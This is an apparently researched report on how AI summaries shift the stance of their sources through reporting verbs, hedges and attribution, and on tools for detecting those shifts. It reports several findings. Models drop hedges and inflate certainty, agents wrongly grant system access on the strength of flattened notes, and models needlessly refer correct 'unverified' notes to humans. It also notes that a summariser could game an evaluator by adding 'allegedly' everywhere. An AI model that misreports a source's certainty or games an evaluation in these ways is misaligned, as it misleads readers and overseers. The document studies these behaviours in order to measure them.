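Under the fidelity standard, a summary keeps the stance of its source. It uses a neutral verb where the source has "said" and keeps the doubt where the source has "claimed". People who ask for a summary usually want to know what is in the document, and this standard gives them that. It is also the easiest standard to apply, because the evaluator needs only the two texts and doesn't have to check whether the claims are true. But a slanted source yields a slanted summary. If a company's press release "reveals" that its product is the safest on the market, a faithful summary keeps that verb, and readers may think the model has checked the claim.

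Under the neutrality standard, a summary uses "said" or an equally plain verb for every speaker, whatever verb the source used. This is most attractive when a model combines several documents. Suppose one newspaper writes that a union "claimed" the employer broke safety rules, and another writes that the employer "said" it followed them. A summary that copied both verbs would cast doubt on the union but not the employer, although neither newspaper drew that contrast. Neutral verbs avoid this problem, leave less room for the model's own leanings, and can be checked with a word search. But if a journalist wrote "claimed" after investigating a statement and finding it false, changing the verb to "said" removes that finding from the summary.

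Under the truth standard, the wording reflects what is known to be true, so established claims get endorsing verbs and false ones get a warning. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts found that most readers take an ordinary news claim as fact even when "said" introduces it. This is the best argument for the standard, because a model that writes "said" before a known falsehood may help to spread it. But the standard depends on the model's information, which may be wrong or out of date. Zahraei and colleagues found that models already report claims they agree with more faithfully than claims they don't, and this standard would excuse that bias. Evaluators would also have to fact-check every claim, and two evaluators with different beliefs would score the same summary differently.

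### The minister who "falsely claimed"

An invented news item shows where the standards conflict:

> The minister falsely claimed on Tuesday that burglaries had halved since the election. Police figures show a fall of 4 per cent.

| Summary | Fidelity | Neutrality | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister falsely claimed that burglaries had halved. | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The minister claimed that burglaries had halved. | Fails | Fails | Fails |
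| The minister said that burglaries had halved. | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The minister said that burglaries had halved, but police figures show a fall of 4 per cent. | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The summary "The minister said that burglaries had halved" misinforms the reader because it leaves out the journalist's verdict on the statement. The journalist reached that verdict by comparing the statement with the police figures, and it is part of what the article reports. Removing it is a stance shift, even though the neutral verb "said" makes the new wording look more careful.

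"Claimed" on its own is slightly better, but it only hints at the journalist's verdict. A reader can't tell whether the journalist found the statement false or merely declined to vouch for it.

The version with the police figures passes all three tests because it replaces the word "falsely" with the evidence for it. This takes a few more words and works only if the source text contains the evidence. If it doesn't, the summary can attribute the verdict: "The newspaper called the minister's statement false." If the newspaper is wrong, perhaps because the minister was using a different set of figures, the summary would still report the article accurately, and the reader would know whose judgement to question.

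Fidelity is therefore the best default, provided that the summary makes clear whose verdict it is reporting. The truth standard applies to what the model adds. If the model has good reason to think the source is wrong, it can say so in a separate sentence, as Zahraei and colleagues allowed. Neutrality is the right standard when someone has asked for it, and some developers build news tools to neutralise or preserve a text's perspective. Evaluators therefore need to know the model's instructions before they count a neutral verb as a fault.

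### Rules for journalists, Wikipedia editors and models

Journalists learn to prefer "said" to other reporting verbs. The Online Journalism Blog (2017) explains that they do this to keep their own views out when they quote people, because even "claimed" suggests that the reporter thinks the statement is untrue.

Wikipedia's Manual of Style treats "said", "wrote", "commented", "described" and "according to" as almost always neutral, and "stated" as usually acceptable. It warns that "asserted" and "claimed" can call a statement's credibility into question, and that "revealed", "confirmed", "noted", "observed", "explained" and "clarified" can imply the statement is true. A coder could easily miss "noted" and "explained", because they sound as mild as "said". "Insisted" and "speculated" suggest how determined or careful the speaker was, which the writer often can't know, while "admit", "confess"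 and even "deny" can imply guilt.

The manual also covers ways of adding doubt without a reporting verb. Quotation marks around a single word, as in a Yale "report", suggest that the thing doesn't deserve the name. "But", "although" and "despite" can make the statement before them look weaker and the one after them stronger. A summary that reads "The contractor said that inspections were carried out, but the ministry said that they were not" puts the ministry's denial last, where it can look stronger. Coders who check only verbs would miss this. In the minister's case, "but" is acceptable because the source text already contrasts the police figures with the statement.

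Wikipedia's editors, like a model writing a summary, work from other people's texts. Under the manual, they may report analysis and interpretation from reliable sources but may not add their own. An editor can therefore report that a newspaper found a statement false, but can't draw that conclusion without a source. The manual also cites a policy under which articles should clearly describe pseudoscientific views as such. Its advice on wording exempts quotations and allows "claim" as a technical term in law, and editors are not meant to apply any of its examples rigidly.

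AI developers' rules are more general. In November 2025, Anthropic published a list of ideal behaviours for its Claude models on political topics. Under it, Claude should use neutral rather than politically loaded terms where possible, be accurate and comprehensive on any topic, and be able to describe each side's views in words that side would recognise and support. The last of these is a useful test for summaries. The contractor would accept "said that inspections were carried out" as a description of its position but would object to "claimed". In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith likewise prefer neutral to loaded terms on contested questions but want Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

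OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models behave. One of the Spec's default rules is to assume an objective point of view, though users can ask for a different one.

These rules work well when a model answers a question in its own voice, but in a summary, neutral wording and accuracy can conflict. Reporting the minister's statement with "said" would satisfy a preference for neutral terms but leave the reader with a false figure. The developer's rules can't settle such a case, so an evaluator should state which standard the test applies.

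### "Alleged" in reports of crime

"Alleged" is a distancing word, but reports of crime need it. Wikipedia's Manual of Style warns that it can imply that a statement is inaccurate, yet accepts both "alleged" and "accused" where someone has asserted wrongdoing and nobody has yet determined whether it happened, as with a person awaiting trial. Take another invented source text:

> Prosecutors allege that Daniel Hall stole the van. His trial begins in May.

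The summary "Daniel Hall, who stole the van, goes on trial in May" states his guilt as fact, in a subordinate clause that few readers would question. If a court acquits him, the summary will have called an innocent man a thief. Its publisher can face a defamation claim, and in some countries a court may treat the summary as contempt.

"Prosecutors said that Hall stole the van" is better, but it no longer shows, as "allege" does, that the claim is an accusation awaiting proof. Readers tend to believe what follows "said". Although a neutral verb is normally the safe choice, here it makes the accusation look more settled than it did in the source.

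Summaries can also add "alleged" where it doesn't belong. Once a court has convicted Hall, "the alleged thief" casts doubt on the verdict. If everyone agrees that the van was stolen and the only dispute is over who took it, "the alleged theft" casts doubt on the owner's story. The *Associated Press Stylebook* advises reporters not to use "alleged" for an event known to have occurred. "Hall allegedly stole the van" correctly applies the doubt to Hall's role, but it doesn't identify the accuser. Wikipedia's manual advises editors to make clear who is making the accusation, because an accusation from prosecutors and one from a business rival deserve different weight.

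### When a summary can drop the attribution

A summary has to drop some attributions to be much shorter than its source, and many of these omissions do no harm. If the source reads "The weather service said that 40 millimetres of rain fell on Sunday", the summary can read "Forty millimetres of rain fell on Sunday". The weather service measured the rain, nobody disputes the figure, and the service has nothing to gain from it.

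The attribution matters when any of those conditions fails. The clearest case is a disputed claim. If a summary drops the attribution from the contractor's statement that inspections took place, it presents one side of the dispute as fact.

When a claim is hedged, the reader needs to know who is unsure. If "The hospital said that the outbreak may have started in its kitchen" becomes "The outbreak may have started in the hospital's kitchen", the reader no longer knows that the hospital itself suspects its kitchen.

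Claims by speakers with a stake in them are easy to miss because the source text may contain no sign of a dispute. If a manufacturer said its drug had no serious side effects and the journalist quoted nobody else, a coder looking for disagreement would find none. But the manufacturer profits if people believe the claim, and a reader who knows who made it can allow for that.

Some summaries keep an attribution but make it vague. "Dr Osei thinks the vaccine will last ten years" might become "Experts say the vaccine will last ten years", which presents one person's opinion as a consensus. Wikipedia's manual discourages phrases like "experts declare" and "research has shown" for this reason, although it permits them in an article's opening if the body supplies the attribution. Vague attribution is similarly excusable in a summary printed above the full article, but not in a note in an AI agent's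 memory, because the agent may never see the original again.

### Effects on human readers

The closest experiments on readers show that changing the tone or framing of a text can change what people think. They did not change reporting verbs, so they cannot show how much effect a single verb would have.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often summaries changed the sentiment of the original. They used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each source text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted any difference between the two labels as a change of framing, and found one in 26.42 per cent of cases on average.

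An earlier draft, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reported an average of 21.86 per cent for four models. The increase comes from two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which Alessa and colleagues added at a reviewer's suggestion. These two changed the label of 42 to 46 per cent of interviews and about 27 per cent of reviews. Averaging all six models' rates on both sets of texts gives the published figure exactly. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current models may do better or worse.

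A changed label isn't always a fault. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, while the method forces a single label on each. In one example from the draft, a customer praises a tablet for several sentences, complains about its storage and then says they are returning it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative, which counts as a change of framing. But the summary mentions the praise, the complaints and the return, and a person might well think it fair. The area chair who oversaw the peer review accepted that a change of sentiment is arguably always bad in a product review, but disagreed that every part of an interview deserves equal weight, since then "there would be no point in summarization".

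UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the same team's test of the effect on people, in which 70 participants read either original reviews or AI summaries of reviews for products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the originals. The often-repeated "32% more likely" is a gap of 32 percentage points, so the relative increase is about 60 per cent. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the unrounded figures of 83.7 and 52.3 per cent and specifies that the summaries were positive.

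That is a large effect, but the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became positive. In the draft's breakdown by model, only 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of the review summaries made that change. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6 to 7 per cent for three of the models and 21 per cent for Phi-3-mini, and that would probably make people less keen to buy. The purchase study therefore shows the effect that a rare and severe failure can have. Combining it with the 26 per cent figure would wrongly suggest that a quarter of summaries have such an effect. The study also tested sentiment, and a summary can change "said" to "claimed" without becoming more positive or negative about a product.

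In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite real political news articles in four versions, combining a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided framing. About 180 Americans read one version each, and 45 others read the original. An extreme tone increased negative emotions and made the articles seem less trustworthy. It also made readers more likely to see bias in balanced articles. Telling people that a language model had modified the article made it seem slightly more trustworthy.

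It is harder to say whether tone or framing mattered more. Khatiwada and colleagues emphasise the harm from extreme sentiment in their abstract, but in their introduction they describe the changes due to sentiment as minimal and say framing influenced perceived bias more. With 45 people per group, the study could easily miss modest differences. The models also left quotations out of some rewritten articles without being asked to, so readers of those versions were responding to the missing quotations as well as to tone and framing, and the design can't separate these effects.

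### Effects on models that read summaries

Attributing a claim in a summary may do little to limit how much an AI agent relies on it. Jhang tested how far one new sentence moves a model's estimate of a conclusion. Hearsay moved the estimate less than fact did, by about 11 per cent for Qwen3-8B, about 21 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and about 24 per cent for OLMo-2-7B.

Presenting the sentence as hearsay raised the share of estimates that moved in the wrong direction, from 16 to 22 per cent for OLMo-2 and from 9 to 12 per cent for gpt-6.1-sol. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, hearsay also weakened sentences against the conclusion more than sentences supporting it. A supporting sentence raised its estimate by 25.4 points as fact and 24.0 as hearsay, while an opposing sentence lowered it by 18.6 points as fact and 13.9 as hearsay. Results for gpt-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same imbalance,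 and those for OLMo-2 showed the opposite. Jhang noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. If it holds for news, "the contractor said" could weaken a denial more than "the ministry said" weakens the accusation, although the verb is the same. Named speakers may also carry more weight than Jhang's anonymous "someone".

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that phrasing mattered more than attribution when agents had to make decisions. Five models decided who could use a computer system, based on a note that overstated a colleague's access level. When the note read "Alice's clearance is admin", every model wrongly granted 81 per cent of the requests. Attributing the claim to a user made no difference to three of the models and almost none to GPT-4o mini, but it cut Claude Haiku 4.5's rate to 47 per cent. Hedging the claim as "Alice is probably an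 admin" had a much larger effect, with the two Claude models granting no requests and the others granting 24 to 40 per cent. But most models treated the hedge "reportedly" like a plain statement. It may be the most accurate translation of a hearsay ending from Turkish or Tariana, but it seems to be a weak warning to another model.

This can cause trouble even when nobody intends harm. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice had been an administrator, someone mentioned it in passing, and her access was later reduced. If the conversation included the change, two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, updated their notes and the agent made no improper grants in 16 requests. If the change happened elsewhere, both products stored a flat statement that Alice had been promoted, with nothing to show how old it was. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other,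 and those 12 were all the requests above Alice's real access level. Each condition had only four conversations, all written for the test, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The mechanism is still plausible, because a claim that was true when someone made it can become false, and the original wording might have prompted the agent to check.

Adding doubt can also do harm. When Kwon gave the models a correct note labelled "unverified", four of the five began referring requests to a human when they should have decided themselves. The rates ranged from 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 74 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. If an evaluator penalises only excessive confidence, a summariser can improve its score by adding "allegedly" to every claim.

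### Sorting shifts by severity

A coder can grade each difference by working through these questions in order:

1. **Does the summary change whose claim it is, how certain it sounds or how far the writer seems to believe it?** If not, there is no stance shift, even if the verb is a loaded one, because the source text used it too.
2. **Did the user ask for the change, or does the summary openly present it as the model's own judgement?** If so, record it but don't count it as a fault.
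3. **Is the claim undisputed, unhedged, unlikely to go out of date and made by someone with no stake in it?** If so, a lost attribution is harmless. A changed verb or added doubt is minor.
4. **For any other claim, could the reader come away with a different idea of whether it is true or who stands behind it?** If not, the shift is minor. If so, it is serious.
5. **Does a serious shift present an accusation against an identifiable person as fact, or will someone act on the summary without seeing the source text?** If either is true, it is severe.

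| Source text | Summary | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The weather service said that 40 millimetres of rain fell. | Forty millimetres of rain fell. | Harmless |
| The weather service said that 40 millimetres of rain fell. | The weather service claimed that 40 millimetres of rain fell. | Minor |
| The minister falsely claimed that burglaries had halved. | The minister said that burglaries had halved. | Serious |
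| The ministry said that the wall may have failed because inspections were skipped. | The ministry revealed that skipped inspections caused the failure. | Serious |
| Prosecutors allege that Hall stole the van. | Hall stole the van. | Severe |

The same change of wording can get different grades in different settings. Shortening "the scan may show a tumour" to "the scan shows a tumour" is a serious fault in a newspaper's account of a celebrity's illness and a severe one in a note to a surgeon. When a summary treats two sides of a dispute differently, such as by using "revealed" for the ministry and "claimed" for the contractor, the coder should grade both wordings together because much of the harm comes from the contrast. Coders will probably disagree most about whether a speaker has a stake in a claim, so it helps to list the speakers and their interests before anyone reads the summaries.

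## Detecting changed markers with word lists, classifiers and model judges

A person can find stance shifts in a few dozen summaries by reading each one beside its source. An evaluator needs software to check thousands of summaries, and needs to know which shifts the software misses.

### From two texts to a list of changes

The earlier flood-wall summary was "The ministry revealed that skipped inspections caused the failure, while the contractor claimed they were carried out." A detector compares it with its source text in five steps.

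1. **Split the summary into claims.** The sentence reports one claim by the ministry and one by the contractor. Each claim has to keep its reporting verb and hedges. A splitter that returns only "skipped inspections caused the failure" has thrown away the words that the detector needs. It also has to replace "they" with "inspections".
2. **Align each claim with the source text.** The detector looks for the source sentence that makes the same claim. For the ministry's claim, that is the sentence beginning "The ministry said".
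3. **Extract the markers.** From both versions it takes the speaker, the reporting verb, the hedges and any other evidential markers.
4. **Compare them.** The ministry's "said" has become "revealed", and its "may" has gone. The contractor's "said" has become "claimed".
5. **Report what it could not compare.** If no source sentence matches a claim, the result should be "uncheckable", because "no change" would be a guess.

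Alignment can fail even when the summary is faithful. Kwon's FACTWASH, a free program that checks an AI system's stored notes against the conversations they came from, matches sentences by the content words they share. It accepts a match if the overlap score is at least 0.25. Kwon chose that threshold after testing several on 109 notes. As the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.50, the number of false alarms hardly changed, but the program caught fewer bad notes. A summary that read "Poor upkeep brought the barrier down" would share no content words with the flood-wall story, so a program of this kind could not check it.

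The detector also needs a rule for how much text around the match to search. A speaker may put the hedge in a separate sentence, as in "Alice has admin. Not sure though." FACTWASH therefore looks for hedges in the matched sentence and its neighbours. It looks for negation and attribution only in the matched sentence, because an earlier version applied a "not" from a neighbouring sentence to an unrelated claim and treated that claim as denied.

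Evaluators should publish the share of uncheckable claims along with the share of changed ones. Otherwise a model that paraphrases heavily can get a good score because the detector can't match its sentences. Kwon reports both figures for each memory system, and the share of sources for which the system stored nothing.

### The seven checks in FACTWASH

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Polarity | The source denied a claim, and the note asserts it |
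| Condition | The note drops an "if" |
| Hedge | The source hedged, and the note is flat |
| Attribution | The note no longer identifies who made the claim |
| Temporal | The source dated the claim, and the note does not |
| Brittle | The note keeps a conclusion without the figures behind it |
| Truncated | A total no longer follows from the figures in the note |

When a check finds a problem, the program either sends the note back for a rewrite or rejects it. It sends back a note that has lost a hedge, because the hedge is still in the source. It rejects a note only if nobody could correct it later.

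All seven checks test whether the note kept something from the source. None tests whether the note added doubt or compares one reporting verb with another. In the flood-wall summary, the hedge check should detect the missing "may", but no check covers the change from "said" to "revealed" or "claimed". FACTWASH's more detailed report does list weakened claims and broadened claims as changes it did not check for.

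Broadening is hard to detect from words alone. "Alice can access the test server" might become "Alice has server access", which is no longer limited to the test server. The obvious sign is a missing modifier ("test"), but Kwon also found one in 86 of 89 notes that should have passed, because shortening a text nearly always removes modifiers.

### Why a list of hedges is never finished

Kwon tested the program's word lists on 105,596 sentences from biomedical papers, encyclopedic text and news, in which other researchers had already marked the relevant words. In the results, precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain the marker, and recall is the share of sentences with the marker that the list flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a list scores well only when both are high.

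| Marker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

English has a small, stable set of words for saying "not", so a list of them can be nearly complete. Kwon searched half of the documents for terms the lists lacked and tested the longer lists on the other half. A new term qualified only if it matched at least ten sentences and annotators had marked at least 60 per cent of the sentences it added. Three negation terms qualified and raised recall from 0.88 to 0.94, after which no candidates were left. The same search raised recall from 0.47 to 0.66 for hedges and from 0.42 to 0.49 for attribution. Kwon describes both as stalling near half, although recall for hedges is closer to two thirds.

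The phrases that remain have little in common. People can mark a claim as hearsay with "overheard" or "scuttlebutt" and hedge it with "my sense is", and no list will contain every such phrase. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions, then added forty terms to the list to catch them. Recall on that set rose from 25 to 92 per cent. On a second set, written afterwards, the program caught two phrases out of 14, or 14 per cent. Three further rounds of additions raised that to four. One of the newly caught phrases was "sources say", which the program had missed because its list contained "said" and "says" but not "say".

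A list of reporting verbs will seem to work very well on the texts it was based on, so the only useful test is on texts its author has not seen.

Incomplete word lists are still good enough for measuring trends. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use, counts ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", in the papers' abstracts. The rate of these hedges fell 22.8 per cent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the rate of assertive verbs such as "demonstrate" and "prove" hardly changed. The hedges missing from the list don't matter much if they make up about the same share of all hedges in both periods. But if writers switched to hedges outside the list, the count would show a decline in hedging that hadn't happened. And because the two sets of abstracts describe different research, the drop can't show that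 a model removed a hedge from any particular claim.

### A model that labels one sentence

Kwon's alternative to a longer list is a model that reads one sentence and answers whether the sentence hedges and whether it attributes the claim to someone. The model must also quote the words that led it to answer yes, and the program discards the answer if those words aren't in the sentence. The model never sees the other text, and ordinary code compares the answers.

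To compare this model (Claude Haiku 4.5) with the word lists, Kwon used 200 sentences for each marker, half of which contained it.

| Marker | Precision: list | Precision: model | Recall: list | Recall: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Attribution | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The model finds considerably more markers with about the same precision, though it still misses two attributions in five. All 400 calls cost 16 cents in total.

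The instructions need careful wording. An early version included example phrases that Kwon had taken from the test set, and the model scored 100 per cent on that set. Without them, it scored 93 per cent.

Finding more markers in single sentences does not necessarily catch more bad notes. In the released program, the model can only soften warnings produced by the word lists, so it reduces false alarms but catches nothing new. When Kwon also let the model raise alarms, the program caught 93 per cent of the bad notes in invented examples with unusual wording. On real notes, it caught no more than before, and all three alarms that the model added were wrong.

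### Asking a model judge directly

A simpler method is to show a model judge the source and the note and ask whether the note would mislead a reader. When Kwon tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model flagged no good notes but missed 14 of the 20 bad ones, mostly because those notes kept the core fact. FACTWASH missed only one bad note, though it also flagged about seven good ones.

On 46 invented items with unusual phrasing, the judge, Haiku, caught 24 of the 26 bad ones, while FACTWASH caught 15. The judge handled phrases that no list contained, but it tended to pass notes that read plausibly, which are the ones people act on.

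FACTWASH's recall of 0.95 on the real notes is probably inflated, because Kwon had set its thresholds on the same collection. The judge had no such advantage, and it had to answer one broad question.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) contains a checklist for conversation summaries, with separate questions on whether the summary attributes every statement to the participant who made it and whether it preserves negations, conditions and qualifiers. A judge that must answer the second question is less likely to pass a summary merely because the fact is there. A further question, about attitudes the participants did not show, might lead the judge to flag "admitted". But no question covers whether the summary's writer believes the speaker. To detect "said" changing to "claimed", an evaluator would need to add one, such as "Does the summary's reporting verb suggest more belief or more doubt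 than the verb in the source?"

### When stance loss is rare

Kwon's most useful result for evaluators is that the failure was rare in a sample of model-written notes. The model wrote 1,415 notes from the public emails of staff at Enron, an American energy company, and Kwon labelled 101 of them without seeing FACTWASH's results. Of the 94 usable notes, 29 were bad, but only two were bad because they had lost a hedge, an attribution or some other limit on the claim. The other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the note recorded that "Lynn works with Steve in logistics."

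Of 20 bad notes from conversations that contained hearsay, 11 (55 per cent) had lost stance in this way, compared with 7 per cent for the emails. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), but its size is uncertain because Kwon sampled and labelled the two sets differently. The conversations were also designed to contain hearsay. In *Manufactured Confidence*, where Kwon first used this setting, each of four models removed the hedge in at least four of five tries. The 55 per cent is therefore an upper limit for conversations of this kind and not an estimate for ordinary talk.

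FACTWASH's precision was 0.73 on the notes Kwon used for tuning and 0.34 on the emails. Even the lower figure overstates how well the program finds the kind of fault it looks for, because a flag counted as correct if the note was bad for any reason. Of the 47 flagged notes from the emails that Kwon labelled, at most two could have had that kind of fault.

A detector's precision falls when the fault is rare, even if the detector works exactly as well as before. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of real stance shifts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the claims that have none. Here is what it would do with 1,000 claims:

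| | Shift in 1 claim in 4 | Shift in 1 claim in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a stance shift | 250 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 200 | 16 |
| False flags | 75 | 98 |
| Precision | 73% | 14% |

In the second column, six of every seven flags are wrong. Evaluators should therefore label a random sample of their own texts before trusting a precision figure measured on someone else's. They can also use that sample to correct the measured rate for the detector's errors.

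Kwon ran FACTWASH on 4,800 machine-written sentences from news summaries that already had human error labels. It blocked 37.5 per cent of the sentences that all three annotators considered clean. Many news summaries drop an attribution harmlessly, and the program does not distinguish harmless losses from serious ones. Anyone who uses it on news would need to add a severity rule.

All of these tests come from one author, Kwon, who labelled the email notes alone. When Kwon relabelled 40 of them without seeing the first labels, 28 got the same label. Kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47. Kwon was also stricter the second time. The tests are small, too. On the memory product mem0, FACTWASH flagged five of eight notes made from hearsay, and with so few notes the true rate could be anywhere from 31 to 86 per cent. The contrast between negation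 and the other markers is the firmest of these results because it rests on far more data and on other people's annotations.

### Finding who said what in the news

Kwon's lists found attribution less often than any other marker. The test sentences for attribution came from PolNeAR, a collection of political news. Newell, Margolin and Ruths (2018) introduced it in *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News* as the largest and most complete of its kind. They count it as attribution when an author quotes, paraphrases or describes what someone else said or thought.

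PolNeAR contains 1,008 articles about the 2016 American presidential campaign, split equally among seven outlets including *The New York Times* and Breitbart. Six trained annotators marked about 24,000 attributions in the articles. Each attribution has up to three parts. The source is the speaker, the cue is the wording that links the speaker to the claim, and the content is the claim. In an example from *PolNeAR v.1.0.0*, the guide to the data by the research group networkdynamics, "we" is the source, "mocked" is the cue, and the presidential ambitions of three Republicans are the content.

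Someone building the extraction step of a detector needs these labels because they connect each reporting verb with its speaker. A program trained on them could list which verbs a summary uses for the ministry and which for the contractor. However, each word in PolNeAR can belong to only one attribution. In "the ministry said that the contractor had admitted skipping inspections", the contractor's admission is part of what the ministry said. PolNeAR's format cannot record both layers, although an older collection called PARC3 can.

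PolNeAR also doesn't record whether a cue suggests belief or doubt, and Martel and colleagues labeled cues only for tone. An evaluator would still have to sort the cues into neutral, distancing and endorsing verbs.

Language models can now do the extraction without special training, though not reliably. In *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026) gave 13 models 43 news articles and asked them to find every statement the reporter had obtained from a source. Students at Santa Clara University had marked 645 such statements. The models also had to identify each source's type, name and title, and the text explaining why the reporter included that source.

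| Model | Finding sourced statements | Naming the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.9% | 85.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 87.9% |

Most of the models were good at naming sources but worse at finding every sourced statement. They were worst at identifying why the reporter included a source, and the best score on that task was 56 per cent.

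Vincent and colleagues report that the models handled "said" and "according to" without trouble. Three of the models failed to find "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests", which has no quotation marks and no named speaker. The same three also failed on a sentence in which a university regent "stressed" that she was speaking only for herself. If a model reliably finds "said" but overlooks rarer reporting verbs, counting the verbs it finds will make a text look more neutral than it is.

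This test used models from 2025 or earlier with reasoning switched off. Current models may well do better, so evaluators should test the model they intend to use on the published articles and labels.

### Classifiers that score each text alone

A summary can sound more certain than its source even when a list of markers would catch no change. Researchers first tried to measure this by training classifiers on human ratings.

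Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, asked trained annotators to read scientific findings from research abstracts and news stories and rate how certain each one sounded on a six-point scale. The number of hedges in a finding, counted with a word list, had a correlation of 0.55 with its rating, so it accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses strong doubt but contains no word from the list.

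Pei and Jurgens also recorded what the certainty was about. A finding can be firm about a number but doubtful about a cause. They distinguished six aspects: number, extent, probability, condition, suggestion (what people should do) and framing (how firmly the writer presents the finding, as in "we suspect" or "we conclude"). Doubt about probability or about what to do made a whole sentence sound much less certain, while doubt about a number or an extent made little difference. A summary that changes "about 250 patients" to "250 patients" therefore distorts the finding less than one that changes "possibly linked" to "linked", though each drops one hedge.

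Their best classifier used SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific text. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.63, and at 0.57 on a random sample of findings.

In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) matched each of 800 findings from papers with a version from a news story or a tweet. People with degrees in the relevant field rated the certainty of each version on a four-point scale. Their classifiers, which sorted findings into three levels of certainty, reached F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.59, averaged over the levels. The general-purpose models they prompted, Llama 2 and two Mistral models, scored 0.30 at best, but this is weak evidence about current models.

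The two versions had different certainty ratings in 60 per cent of the pairs, but the raters agreed only weakly (kappa 0.20). With agreement that low, two equally certain versions will often get different ratings by chance. Belem and colleagues later compared the two versions directly, using news stories from the same collection, and found a change in only 24 per cent. The samples and scales differ, but some of the gap is probably noise from rating each text separately.

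Scoring texts separately can also miss increases in certainty, as Belem and colleagues showed in a controlled test. They had two models lightly edit 400 findings to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, then scored the original and edited versions with classifiers of both earlier types. The classifiers detected decreases in certainty but missed most increases. One of them gave "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis in SMA" a probability of 0.997 of sounding certain. Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" raised that only to 0.999, because the original score was already close to the maximum.

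Replacing the classifier with a newer model did not solve this. When Belem and colleagues had gpt-5.4-nano rate the certainty of each text on its own, from 0 to 1, it often gave both versions the same score. This is a serious weakness when checking AI summaries for inflation, because identical scores don't show that the certainty has changed.

### Comparing two texts side by side

Belem and colleagues therefore had a model judge read both versions together. Their definition starts from an imaginary function c that gives the certainty of a text as a number from 0 to 1. The difference score for a source text and its rewrite is

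δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

A positive δ means that the rewrite inflated the certainty of the source, a negative δ means that it deflated it, and zero means that it kept it the same. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero, which is the sum of the upward rate (δ above zero) and the downward rate (δ below zero). If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their sources and 15 sound less certain, the distortion rate is 45 per cent and the ratio of inflation to deflation is 2. The average δ can hide these errors, because a model that inflates and deflates equally often would have an average near zero while misreporting many claims.

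The judge, gpt-5.4-mini, estimates the difference in c directly, without measuring c for either text. It answers which text communicates its main finding more confidently, choosing from "clearly A", "slightly A", "no clear difference", "slightly B" and "clearly B", which the researchers convert to a scale from −2 to 2. The judge has to explain its reasoning before it answers. The researchers label the texts only A and B, so the judge can't favour one for being the original.

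Models sometimes choose a text because of its position, so the judge compares every pair in both orders. If it picks the same text both times but more strongly once, the weaker answer counts. If it picks a different text each time, the pair counts as a tie. That happened in 7 to 18 per cent of the scientific pairs, depending on the model and the task. Belem and colleagues passed such cases to a stronger model, which rated half of them as ties and failed to settle another third.

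In early tests on the controlled pairs, the judge did far better than the classifiers:

| What the edit did (100 pairs each) | Judged more certain | Judged less certain | Tie | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised certainty | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Lowered certainty | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Left certainty alone | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

In the last row, the judge labeled 13 of 100 supposedly equal pairs as changed, and it labeled them as inflated about twice as often as deflated. Belem and colleagues found that most models they studied also inflate more often than they deflate. Thirteen pairs are too few to show that the judge is biased toward inflation, and some of the pairs may not have been exactly equal. Still, an evaluator who uses this method should include many unchanged pairs to measure how often the judge wrongly labels them as inflated.

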